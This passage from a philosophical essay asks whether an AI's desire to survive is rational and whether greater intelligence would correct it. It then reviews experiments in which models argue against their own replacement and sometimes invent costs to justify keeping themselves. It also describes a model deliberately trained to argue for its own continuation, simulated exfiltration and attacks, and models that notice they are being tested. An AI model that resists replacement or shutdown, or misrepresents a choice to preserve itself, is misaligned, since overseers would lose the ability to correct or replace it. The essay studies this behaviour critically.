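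One can reply that a clear reasoner would keep means and ends apart. She would remember what the money was for and stop collecting it if the shops closed for ever. In the worked example, an agent that gave survival no weight as an end would score 0.8 without the intrinsic desire to survive and 0.6 with it, so it would refuse to turn survival from a means into an end. If a building were falling on it, the agent might have no time to work out what its survival is good for, but it could adopt a rule of thumb about getting out of the way and set the rule aside when staying was worth more.

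This is a good reply for an agent that decides which desires to acquire, but Mill's miser never decided to love money. An agent whose desires shift as it learns could likewise come to value survival for its own sake before considering whether to. If it then asked whether to keep the desire, it would judge the desire by a standard that already included it. Omohundro's argument would then support protecting a desire that the same agent would have refused a year earlier.

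The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes another way for values to change, which he calls value systematisation. An agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as physicists came to explain falling apples and orbiting planets with one law. Suppose an agent wants to finish its catalogue, repair its telescope and answer astronomers' letters. It notices that it must keep running to do any of these things, and adopts its own continued existence as the value that unites them.

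This would be a poor way for the agent to simplify its values. A person needs oxygen for every project, but that doesn't make breathing the purpose of those projects. The agent could instead value the progress of astronomy, which is just as simple and would give it no reason to refuse a successor that did all three jobs equally well. A clear reasoner would notice that the two values lead to different choices when such a successor is available. If it judged them by the desires it started with, it would choose astronomy. But if it also cared about having simple values, and had already given up most of its other interests to get them, it might settle for survival.

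Removing inconsistencies doesn't reliably strengthen the desire either. Suppose an agent prefers another year of running to finishing its catalogue, finishing its catalogue to helping its users, and helping its users to another year of running. Someone could keep charging it a small fee to exchange each option for the one it prefers. Omohundro thinks a self-improving system would want to remove such weaknesses. It could do so by ranking survival first or last, and consistency alone favours neither. Bostrom makes the related point that inconsistent beliefs do little harm to an agent that never expects to meet anyone who would exploit them.

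### When "my survival" no longer picks anything out

An agent can judge a change by its present desires only if it knows what it desires. Peter de Blanc describes how this condition can fail in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's goal may refer to things in its model of the world. If the agent later replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not contain those things, and the agent can then no longer use the goal to tell which outcomes are better.

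"My survival" could easily become such a goal. Suppose an agent at first thinks of itself as one program on one machine, either running or not. It then learns that several machines share its work, that its memory is stored somewhere else, and that operators often pause it and restart it from a copy. Its model now has dozens of possibilities instead of two, and none of them is labelled as the agent's survival.

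Bostrom mentions de Blanc's paper in a footnote and says that an agent might rewrite its goal to fit its new picture of the world. De Blanc proposes matching states of the old model with states of the new one that behave similarly when the agent acts. If the agent went from running to not running in the old model when someone pulled a plug, it can look for whatever changes in the same way in the new model. But several things may change at once when someone pulls the plug, and the agent never had to distinguish between them under its old goal.

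Whether the agent keeps the desire can depend on what "my survival" means. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to survival and its other aims (*w* = 0.5), and its chance of achieving those other aims is 0.6 if it keeps the desire and 0.8 if it removes it. If "my survival" means that at least one copy is running, the chance of surviving might be 0.99 with the desire and 0.97 without it. Keeping the desire then scores 0.795 and removing it scores 0.885, so the agent would remove it. If "my survival" means that *this process* is running, the chances might be 0.6 and 0.1. The scores are then 0.6 and 0.45, so the agent would keep the desire.

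An agent that is unsure what counts as its survival can't settle the question by consulting its desire to survive, because it doesn't yet know what that desire is for. It could ask which reading of "survival" would best satisfy its other desires, such as finishing its work or staying in touch with people who know it. An agent that wants only to survive doesn't have this option. It would have to choose arbitrarily, or decide that one kind of continued existence is more worth having.

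### Present desires as the only standard

All these calculations measure success by the agent's own desires. This assumption is sensible for predicting what an agent would do if it chose its changes well, but much more questionable for finding out whether a desire is open to rational criticism.

Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays would pass the same test. Suppose that on a Monday someone offers him a pill that would make him care about pain every day. If he took it, he would move his operation from Tuesday to Wednesday. That would be worse by his present desires, so he would refuse the pill.

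A Humean can say the man has chosen correctly, but on Parfit's view he has used a bad desire to justify that same desire. An agent that cares above all about existing, even in an endless dreamless sleep, might refuse to delete that desire for the same reason, and its refusal would not be evidence that the sleep was worth having. Likewise, if an agent without the desire refused to acquire it, that would not be evidence that survival was worthless.

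*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* distinguishes choosing good means to an end from choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. An agent that could choose its ends this way might keep a desire to survive because it found conscious life worth having, or give it up because it saw no value in bare existence, even if means-end reasoning favored the opposite choice. Omohundro and Bostrom don't assume that agents can do this. Their argument would still partly apply to such an agent, since it would want to protect the ends it had good reason to keep.

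## Whether greater intelligence would correct the desire

An agent that is good only at finding means to its ends has little reason to question a desire to survive. But if the desire is a mistake, one might expect a much more intelligent agent to recognize this, as a good mathematician spots an error in a proof. Many writers on the risks of artificial intelligence think that greater intelligence would not have this effect.

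### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent or unintelligent it was. One of his examples is an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent agent might not be able to have a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

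Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. His example is Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no stand on whether the man is irrational. The man could plan superbly, and so be very intelligent, while lacking some sensitivity to reasons that a fully rational person would have.

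Parfit could accept the orthogonality thesis. If engineers built a brilliant agent that wanted above all to exist in an endless dreamless sleep, he could call it brilliant and say that it wanted something worthless. Because the thesis is compatible with his view, Hume's followers can't use it to show that no desire is irrational in itself.

Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. If Hume is right, an agent can't acquire new goals just by learning more, which supports the thesis. But Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate. The agent's existing desires might be strong enough to override those beliefs. The agent might become extremely intelligent without ever forming beliefs that motivate. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

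It is easy to imagine a desire to survive persisting in someone who judges that kind of survival worthless. A woman might become convinced that an endless sleep is worthless and feel some inclination to give it up, but still want it so much that she pays for it.

### Armstrong's narrower version

Armstrong thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient, for example, could hardly have become intelligent. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that the agent would need twenty years to check what they were. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. The bare desire to survive is presumably one of these.

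If no efficient agent could have its own survival as its final goal, Armstrong's argument implies that a society that badly wanted to build one would always fail, even with a million years and huge resources. No pattern of rewards could train such an agent, and no environment could cause one to evolve. Armstrong finds such claims extraordinarily strong, and they are especially hard to believe about survival, since natural selection has already produced intelligent animals that are very attached to staying alive. He also thinks that if people can program an AI at all, they could build one with any goal that even a single human being has had. If one person really would pay for the endless sleep, then people could build an AI with the same goal.

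All this concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an online essay, objects that Armstrong argues only against the view that every superintelligence people design would have one of a small set of goals. Someone could reject that view and still expect intelligent agents to lose certain desires more often than not. In a recent philosophical dispute about this kind of likelihood, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne maintain that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours, and Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replies that they have not shown that extremely powerful systems will come into destructive conflict with humanity. The orthogonality thesis can't settle that dispute or the question of whether a desire to survive would usually persist as intelligence increased.

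### What would make the desire dissolve

For greater intelligence to dissolve the bare desire to survive by correcting it, three things would have to be true:

1. Survival as such is not worth wanting.
2. A sufficiently capable reasoner would discover this.
3. The discovery would change what the reasoner wants.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists similar conditions for morality. Objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and any such agent that knew them would have to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical about it but doesn't rule it out.

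Hume's followers reject the first premise. They hold that there is no truth about whether survival is worth wanting, so a more intelligent agent would have nothing to find.

People who believe in such truths don't have to accept the premise either. It is plausible about an endless dreamless sleep but much less so about an uneventful afternoon awake, which Nagel would count as worth something. If he is right, better reasoning could preserve the desire to survive or even create it. An agent that wanted conscious life for its own sake would find a good reason to keep wanting it. The agent that catalogues stars, which had never cared whether it existed, might start to care if it was conscious.

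Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.3 chance that survival is not worth wanting, a 0.3 chance that it is, and a 0.4 chance that there is no truth about it. She also thinks that if there is a truth, a superintelligence would have a 0.8 chance of discovering it and, if it did, a 0.8 chance of wanting accordingly. The chance that it would discover that survival is not worth wanting and lose the desire is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.19. The chance that it would discover that survival is worth wanting and keep or acquire the desire is the same. If she becomes certain that a superintelligence would discover any truth there was and want accordingly, both figures rise to 0.3. Her confidence in its intelligence therefore gives her no reason to expect one result more than the other.

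### Whether a capable reasoner would find the truth

The online essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends a version of the second premise. An AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and would know that there can't be a married bachelor. The essay argues that if the AI could discover truths like these, it could also discover what is worth wanting. It would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The essay still gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about one half.

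The commenter with the best answer agrees with Parfit that indifference to future Tuesdays is crazy, but thinks it may be compatible with perfect intelligence. A false belief about what is possible may turn out to be incoherent, and a good reasoner can then find the mistake. False views about what is worth wanting don't seem to be incoherent. The commenter compares the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many clusters, each of them coherent. People who reason move along a strand towards greater coherence, but nothing marks the true cluster, and from most starting points they might never reach it.

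The author replied that reasoning lets us grasp new truths as well as making our beliefs coherent. Someone who at first saw nothing irrational in the Tuesday man might change their mind on reflection, as people sometimes do. But Nagel and Raz both thought hard about the value of being alive and reached different conclusions, and neither was obviously confused. A more intelligent philosopher might be able to say which of them was right, but it is hard to know what she would notice that they missed.

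One can also make the second premise true by definition. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, another online essay, defines intelligence to include the ability to tell what is valuable from what is worthless. On that definition, a superb planner that wanted the endless sleep for its own sake might not count as fully intelligent. But we would still have to ask whether its planning ability made it more likely to change its mind.

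### Whether the discovery would change anything

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, concentrates on the third premise. He points out that the orthogonality thesis, which is about intelligence and goals, allows a superintelligence to understand morality perfectly. Such a system might write the best papers in ethics and have no interest in acting on their conclusions. In the same way, an agent might write the definitive paper on why bare survival is worthless, answer every objection, and still arrange to be kept alive in an endless sleep.

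Externalists think that someone can sincerely judge that she ought to do something and yet have no motivation to do it. Internalists deny this. According to a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accept or lean towards moral realism, while 41 per cent are inclined to internalism and 45 per cent to externalism. An externalist who takes the same view of truths about what is worth wanting will reject the third premise, since an agent could know such a truth and not care.

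Dung thinks even the strongest internalism gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to behave well. He considers a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent moral advice but feels no pull to follow it. Strong internalists allow that there could be such a person, but they say she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses the word "ought" without fully meaning it. Similarly, they would have to say that the agent with the paper on survival hasn't genuinely judged its survival to be worthless, however good its arguments are. That agent will go on wanting to survive. Internalists can save the third premise in this way only by making the second harder to satisfy, because an agent could then be extremely intelligent and still not count as having discovered the truth.

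Some agents would already have a reason to respond to criticism of their desire to survive. The essay on whether the orthogonality thesis is obvious quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that if you really accept a practical version of the thesis, you can't regard education as a means of moral improvement. A commenter on the essay answers that knowledge helps people achieve their goals, and most people already have some moral goals. Likewise, an agent that wanted to want only worthwhile things would have a motive to drop its desire to survive if it found that survival was worthless. An agent that wanted only to survive would lack this motive.

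### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that writers on AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise of the usual argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon say the first premise is about general intelligence, the sort people have but more of it, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill in reaching a given goal. They think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but that the conclusion doesn't follow because the senses differ.

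Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A program that plays the board game Go is like the soldier as long as it thinks only about the board. If it works out that it can't win when switched off, it has started to think like the general, and they ask why it should stop there rather than consider whether some things are more important than winning at Go. We can ask the same about an agent that wants to survive. If it can work out that controlling the power stations would help it last longer, why would it never ask whether lasting longer is worthwhile?

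Müller and Cannon consider four answers that a defender of the orthogonality thesis might give:

- intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals;
- they can, but they wouldn't;
- they would reflect, but never revise their goals as a result;
- they would revise their goals, but not act on the new ones.

They reject all four, because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

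Häggström agrees with them about the first and last answers. A superintelligence can do whatever people can do, including reflect, and a goal is just what an agent acts to achieve. He thinks how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals is an open question and may depend on how people design it. But he largely accepts the third answer, because the agent would judge any change by its present goal. So he expects it to revise its final goal rarely or never, except in special cases such as threats and bargains.

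He also explains why the agent wouldn't reason its way out of the desire. The agent can consider any thought that we can, but it won't accept one it has no reason to think true. More intelligence makes a person less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If a Go program understands "better" to mean "wins more games of Go", it will correctly deny that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when no game depends on the promise. Likewise, an agent that understands "worth doing" to mean "helps me survive" can ask whether surviving is worth doing, and will always answer yes.

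A critic of the desire is asking a different question, which a superintelligence would presumably understand too. Häggström grants that it could learn that killing everyone would increase suffering or break the Ten Commandments, but he thinks it would reply with something like "Yes, but so what". This seems right about an agent whose final goal can't change in response to what it learns. But Häggström admits that the argument is somewhat circular, since such stable goals might not be possible if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true.

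A defender of the orthogonality thesis also has to explain why humans revise their goals if superintelligences wouldn't. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. A hunger striker, for example, refuses food for the sake of something else but is still hungry. If so, the love of life might be another drive that reflection doesn't change. This would fit Hume's description of it as an instinct, but not the case of someone who calmly stops minding whether she lives another month.

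Dung also suggests that people and AI systems get their goals in different ways. Developers can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward, even a meaningless one. Some systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earns points. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system that was good at a wide range of real tasks. If they couldn't, very capable systems might share some goals. Staying in existence helps with so many tasks that it could be one of them, so shared goals wouldn't obviously favour the critic.

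### Learning what a goal is

Reflection might begin before an agent has a definite goal to protect. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that an agent told to maximise paperclips would first have to find out what that means. It would need to know, for example, whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if nobody is left to clip paper with it. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the agent would have to learn its final goal.

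It is hard to see how greater intelligence could correct an intrinsic desire to survive. If the agent corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen still discusses this problem in *Machines learning values* (2020). In an earlier paper, he suggests that the standard could be overall coherence among the agent's beliefs and possible goals, which he thinks is substantial enough to guide the agent but too formal to be a goal itself.

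The goal "survive" needs interpreting at least as much as "maximise paperclips", since an agent that can be copied has to work out what would count as its survival. Petersen thinks that such an agent would find no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that shares its goals. It would also find no sharp line between its own goals and those of the people who made it, or between theirs and other people's. To form a coherent goal, it would have to take everyone's goals into account, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is. If he is right, a vague desire to survive might widen into concern for other people's projects. Or the agent might conclude that its designers had only wanted it to avoid hazards such as stairs, and come to treat its survival as a means rather than an end.

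Several of these steps are doubtful. An agent that cares about *this running process* can draw a fairly sharp line around what it cares about. And even if there is no sharp line between an agent's goals and its designers', the agent may not care what they intended, just as children often understand what their parents planned for them and do something else. Petersen himself doesn't think coherence is enough to make an agent ethical. He cites Allan Gibbard, who imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula seeking to maximise suffering.

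Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He accepts that his argument may not apply to an agent whose goal is simple enough for programmers to specify exactly. The goal "keep this program running on this machine" might be simple enough.

Petersen also uses the Tuesday case against Bostrom. He argues that if the man starts to mind the pain whenever Tuesday arrives, his final goals change twice a week, which makes him a bad planner by Bostrom's own standards. This is a fair point, but it doesn't apply to a stable desire to survive, like that of the woman whose desire for the endless sleep doesn't change from day to day.

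*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a more recent online essay, makes a more modest claim. Any agent with a goal has to rank some steps towards it as better than others, and the essay treats this ranking as a simple kind of moral reasoning. But it accepts that the final goal can stay fixed while the agent ranks the steps. An agent that wanted only to survive could therefore become very good at judging ways to survive without ever asking why it should survive.

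### Where reflection might end

Someone who doubts that there are truths about what is worth wanting could still judge an agent's desires by what the agent would want after ideal reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that we can't forever aim to approximate the people we would become in ideal conditions, and that we have to actively create ourselves, often here and now.

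Reflection may not settle whether an agent should keep its desire to survive, partly because there are many ways to reflect. Suppose an agent makes two copies of itself and gives each a thousand years to think about the question. One begins with poets who loved being alive and the other with the Stoics. Both end up well informed and consistent, but the first wants to survive and the second doesn't mind whether it does. The agent could follow the copy whose conclusion it already prefers, but then the copies' reflection would have played no part in its choice. It could also toss a coin or decide which way of thinking it respects more, but facts about how the copies reflected don't determine which one it should follow.

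Carlsmith also worries about how far to trust a much wiser version of oneself. He imagines choosing between the favourite world of a vastly enhanced "galaxy Joe" and a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can see for himself. If an agent's enhanced self reported that existence was worthless, and the agent could not follow the explanation, it might similarly hesitate to trust the report.

Häggström, at Armstrong's suggestion, pictures an agent's final goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the agent revises it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it always ends up at the goal that morality prescribes. The point might also have a moderate number of possible resting places, or none, in which case the agent would keep revising its goal forever.

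If an agent could settle on any of several sets of values, one that began by loving its own existence might settle on a refined version of that love, and an equally intelligent one that began by loving the stars might settle on astronomy. Häggström says that the designers' main task would then be to work out which sets of values are better and start the agent where it will drift towards one of them. A designer who didn't want a system to value its own survival would have to arrange this at the beginning, and couldn't count on the system to lose the desire later.

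## What present AI systems show about wanting to continue

Developers already influence what language models write about their own survival, sometimes without meaning to. In experiments, some models argue against being replaced or write that they would rather keep running. Before concluding that such a model has an intrinsic desire to survive, we have to rule out that it is treating survival as a means to finishing a task, or imitating what people write when they face death or dismissal.

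### Asking a model whether to replace itself

Asking a model whether it wants to survive tells us little, because developers may have trained it to say no. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether a model's answers stayed consistent when its role changed. They asked models whether a company should switch from one AI system to another, and gave them both systems' scores on three to five standard tests. The new system always had the higher average score, by up to five percentage points. Each model made every choice twice with the same scores, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed replacement.

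The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when cast as that system, but recommended replacing it when cast as the replacement. A model that gives the same recommendation in both roles is consistent, even if it favours the old system, since it may think that a small gain isn't worth the trouble of switching. They ran 1,000 scenarios on 23 models. Thirteen reversed themselves more than 40 per cent of the time, whereas random answers would produce a rate of 25 per cent. The rate was 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast and 3.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

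In one scenario, the replacement scored higher than the current system on all four tests, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. The model in the role of the current system noted this in its reasoning, then wrote, "I should mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention." The prompt had not mentioned these costs. Models in the role of the replacement tended to dismiss such costs and call a small gain a critical advantage.

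The models may simply have been arguing for whichever system the prompt told them they were, although we would suspect a hidden motive in a person who invented excuses like this. A barrister also changes her arguments when she changes sides, and she needn't care what happens to either client. Arguing for an assigned side would explain why the models recommended themselves even as replacements, when they were not yet in use and had no position to preserve.

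As a partial answer to this, the researchers also asked models to compare the two systems as outsiders. The choice made by Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model from China, matched the one it made as an outsider about 87 per cent of the time when it was cast as the replacement, but only 32 per cent of the time when it was cast as the system in use and at risk of shutdown. That gap is some evidence of more than ordinary side-taking, but imitation could still explain it. People write a great deal in defence of their own jobs, and a model could have learned to do the same.

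### How close this comes to the successor test

The ideal successor would be exactly as good as the agent at achieving the agent's aims other than survival. Here the successor is always slightly better, and the scores measure test performance, which may not be what the model cares about, if it cares about anything.

We can allow for the first difference. If the successor is better by *g*, accepting it is worth *u* + *g* and refusing it at no cost is worth *u* + *s*, so the agent refuses whenever *g* is less than *s*. An agent with a weak intrinsic desire to survive would thus resist a slightly better successor but accept a much better one. Migliarini and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with reversals most common when the gap was below two points and rarer as it grew.

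However, a bias towards one's assigned role would produce the same pattern. For example, suppose a neutral judge thinks switching is worth the trouble only for a gain of at least 1.5 points, and a model favours whichever system it is cast as by 1 point. The model will then recommend switching for a gain of 0.5 points when cast as the replacement, but only for a gain of 2.5 points when cast as the system in use. Between those values, its recommendation will depend on its role. In most of the models examined, the neutral verdicts did fall between those of the two roles. The 1-point bias could reflect a desire to survive, but it could equally come from playing the assigned role.

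The smallest gaps come closest to the ideal test but are also the hardest to interpret, because the open model gpt-oss-20b usually kept the old system at these gaps even as a neutral judge. Its refusal to be replaced there therefore needs no special explanation. In a better test, researchers would tell the model that switching has no downside and that the successor has already inherited its notes and unfinished work, then penalize refusal. If the model still refused, caution or devotion to its task would be a much less plausible explanation. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for separating the two kinds of motive.

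In one version of their test, Migliarini and colleagues made it more harmful to keep the old system, which was known to write malicious or vulnerable code more often than its replacement. Of the six models tested, three reversed themselves less often than before and three more often, with rates from 31 to 78 per cent. But the harm would fall on the company, so unless we know how much a model cares about the company's security, we can't treat its refusal as a sacrifice it is willing to make.

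### How wording and reasoning change the result

Small additions to the prompt had large effects. The table gives the reversal rates for two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| What the prompt adds | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer the same question | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
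| Put the company's utility above personal interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The researchers conclude from the 32.1 per cent in the last row that self-preservation competes with explicit instructions. But a model can also fail to follow an instruction without having a desire that opposes it. The figures for the reasoning version also need some caution, because its rate with nothing added had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs.

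Reasoning for longer also lowered the rate in gpt-oss-20b, from 69.8 per cent at the lowest setting to 54.8 at the middle one and 37.9 at the highest. This bears only indirectly on whether reflection weakens a desire to survive, because the task was to work out which system was better, not whether the models' own survival was worth wanting. More reasoning may have helped them detect an inconsistency between their advice and the scores, a fault that even Hume's followers can criticise.

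Some models also seem to have noticed they were being tested. One wrote, "Maybe the test is a trick". A model that recognised the test might hide its preference, so the researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with this recognition in two models. Reversals did not increase in either model, so there was no sign that either had been hiding a stronger preference.

A low rate doesn't show good judgement either. In 23.7 per cent of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended against whichever system it was cast as. When the scenarios used real models' names and scores, it agreed at least half the time to be replaced by each of nearly all its rivals, including some with lower scores. It may have learned to defer to any challenger. If so, its readiness to be replaced doesn't reflect a judgement about the value of survival, any more than another model's resistance does.

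### Training a model to argue for its own continuation

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, deliberately trained a model to value its own continued operation, an attitude that other researchers look for in AI systems. They first gave GPT-4.1 a short statement of principles for an assistant that holds this as a central value. Under these principles, the assistant should argue against shutdown, suggest alternatives such as delay or migration, admit its conflict of interest and accept that humans have the last word. GPT-4.1 then wrote three answers following the principles to each of 454 questions, and the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the resulting 1,362 examples.

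They prepared three versions of the answers. The first was GPT-4.1's original attempt. The second was GPT-4.1's rewrite of that attempt, which made the reasons for continuing more explicit and persistent. For the third, a different model removed the assistant's personal stake from the rewrite, so that "I do want to keep answering questions" became a remark about how useful it is to keep the system available.

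The training examples were single questions and answers. The test used 36 new scenarios involving events such as shutdown, replacement and migration, with up to eight exchanges each. Another model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. The explicit rewrites had the strongest effect. In one scenario, which scored 8, the trained model was a university help-desk assistant during a change of account systems. The user kept asking for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that the university leave it running, on the grounds that it had built up knowledge of the users' problems.

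A little over a thousand short examples can make a small model argue for its own continuation in new conversations. However, those conversations were on the same subject as the training questions, which also covered shutdown and when to retire AI systems. The comparison between versions is also limited, because the answers with no personal stake still recommended continuation and gave practical reasons for it. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a model learns the behaviour without any reasons.

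The trained attitude may not be an intrinsic desire, even though continued operation is a central value in the principles. In its answers, the help-desk assistant defends the attitude by pointing to lost context, interrupted relationships and unfinished work, but a good successor could preserve the context and relationships and finish the work. If the assistant stopped objecting once a successor had its records, its attitude would look instrumental. If it kept objecting, it might want to survive for its own sake, or it might just be repeating a speech it had learned.

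The spread of a behaviour to new cases doesn't show that there is a desire behind it either. In the same paper, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to put its answers to maths problems in a box. When the examples showed only the boxes, the model boxed 10.3 per cent of its answers to questions that weren't about maths. When every example began with a sentence stating that the model always boxed its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5 per cent, but nobody would infer that the model wanted boxes for their own sake. A sentence that didn't mention boxes also raised the figure, to 62.5 per cent, and the researchers can't explain why.

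Training can also push a model the other way. In one experiment, developers trained Qwen3-32B to answer according to a philosophy of impermanence, hoping to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. Before this training, the model committed murder or exfiltration in at least 40 per cent of the simulated scenarios that tested for them. One training method reduced this to about 4 per cent while largely preserving the model's score on a separate test of ability, and some others reduced it further. But in other versions, further training on unrelated material undid much of the effect. At the worst point, one version had lost 88 per cent of its improvement, and another, which had first been trained on documents about the philosophy, had lost 39 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run.

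An agent of the kind Omohundro describes would protect its attitude to survival from being changed by further training, but present AI models do not control how they are trained. A developer could therefore change how a model talks about its survival while trying to teach it something else.

### Imitating human talk about survival

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that models' talk of survival comes from human writing. A language model has to continue whatever text it receives, and human writing about death contains many pleas, excuses and expressions of fear. They attribute the appearance of self-preservation to "the statistical weight of human survival discourse".

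One study tested twelve models with a statement about shutdown. The statement appeared alone in one condition and after a fictional history of the model's reasoning in another. In the third, the prompt first reminded the model that it had no self, goals or continuity. Each condition was run ten times on each model, and a program scored the replies for protests, emotional appeals, attempts to negotiate and first-person justifications. The fictional history increased such language in ten of the twelve models, most of all in Qwen3-32B. The reminder reduced it in most of them.

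Imitation explains these results well. A model imitating human writing would tend to give a story about a reasoning machine facing shutdown a familiar kind of ending, and a different ending if reminded that the machine has no self. But a model that really wanted to continue might also say more about that desire after a long build-up, and less after being told that it had no wants. A stronger test would compare models trained on different amounts of human writing about survival.

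A model could be imitating people and still have a desire to survive, since people learn many of their own desires from others. To show that it is only imitating, one would have to show that its talk about survival doesn't guide its actions when it could say one thing and do another.

A simulation of scarce resources gives some evidence of how far behaviour depends on the way a situation is described. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents needed energy to keep going, and could share it or attack each other for it. Under extreme scarcity, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt called the situation a game. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked under either description. These percentages could come from as few as six trials per condition, so one shouldn't make much of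 their size. Still, an agent that wanted above all to survive would have no obvious reason to care less about survival when the situation was called a game, unless it took the word to mean that nothing real was at stake.

### What reviewers make of the evidence

Researchers at several organisations have reported models that resist shutdown. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes this resistance to the pursuit of goals rather than a survival instinct. That is a reasonable guess about a system with a task to finish, but the evidence cannot establish it.

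Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of dangerous properties in AI systems. Only two bore on self-preservation, and both pointed towards it. The reviewers rated it "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. They think the two studies can't distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour triggered by the scenarios. The prompts made the threat obvious and gave the models explicit goals, so the models might have been playing a role or following instructions. In one study, the models sometimes justified themselves by citing their value to the organisation.

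Identifying an intrinsic desire is harder still, because it requires evidence that a model resists being ended even when its goals are safe. These studies leave it unclear whether the models were protecting their goals. The review stopped collecting studies in August 2025, so it doesn't cover later experiments by Migliarini and colleagues or by de la Fuente and Conmy. Those experiments use better comparisons, but neither group offers a model a successor that would pursue all of its goals.

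### What a model counts as itself

A desire to survive must also be a desire for something in particular to survive, and a language model could take itself to be its parameters, a single conversation or a whole line of related models. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers train models on five such ideas of themselves, called weights, instance, family, goal and preference. Each idea defines what "I" refers to, what counts as its continuing and what counts as its end. The researchers want to know whether changing what a model states about itself also changes how it behaves.

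The interpretation of the other experiments depends on what counts as survival. Shutting down one running copy of a model would end that instance but leave the weights untouched, so refusing shutdown could serve survival if that means keeping the instance running, but would be pointless if it means preserving the weights.

Migliarini and colleagues found a few hints about which idea models act on. Resistance fell when the prompt described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the system in use. Under its own name, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred its successor Gemini 3 Pro to itself in 89 per cent of trials, but preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. A model that identified with its family would be expected to choose this way, but so would one that thought a related system would be easier to install, or one that had picked up a liking for its maker's products. The researchers can't tell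 whether the preference comes from what the models know about product families or from deliberate training.

Developers may also try to shape how a model thinks about its own existence. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mainly for its model Claude to read, and aims to keep the rest of Claude's training consistent with it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is unsure whether Claude has interests that matter morally. Anthropic wants Claude to explore "its own existence with curiosity and openness", and not to see itself as a science-fiction android or a digital human.

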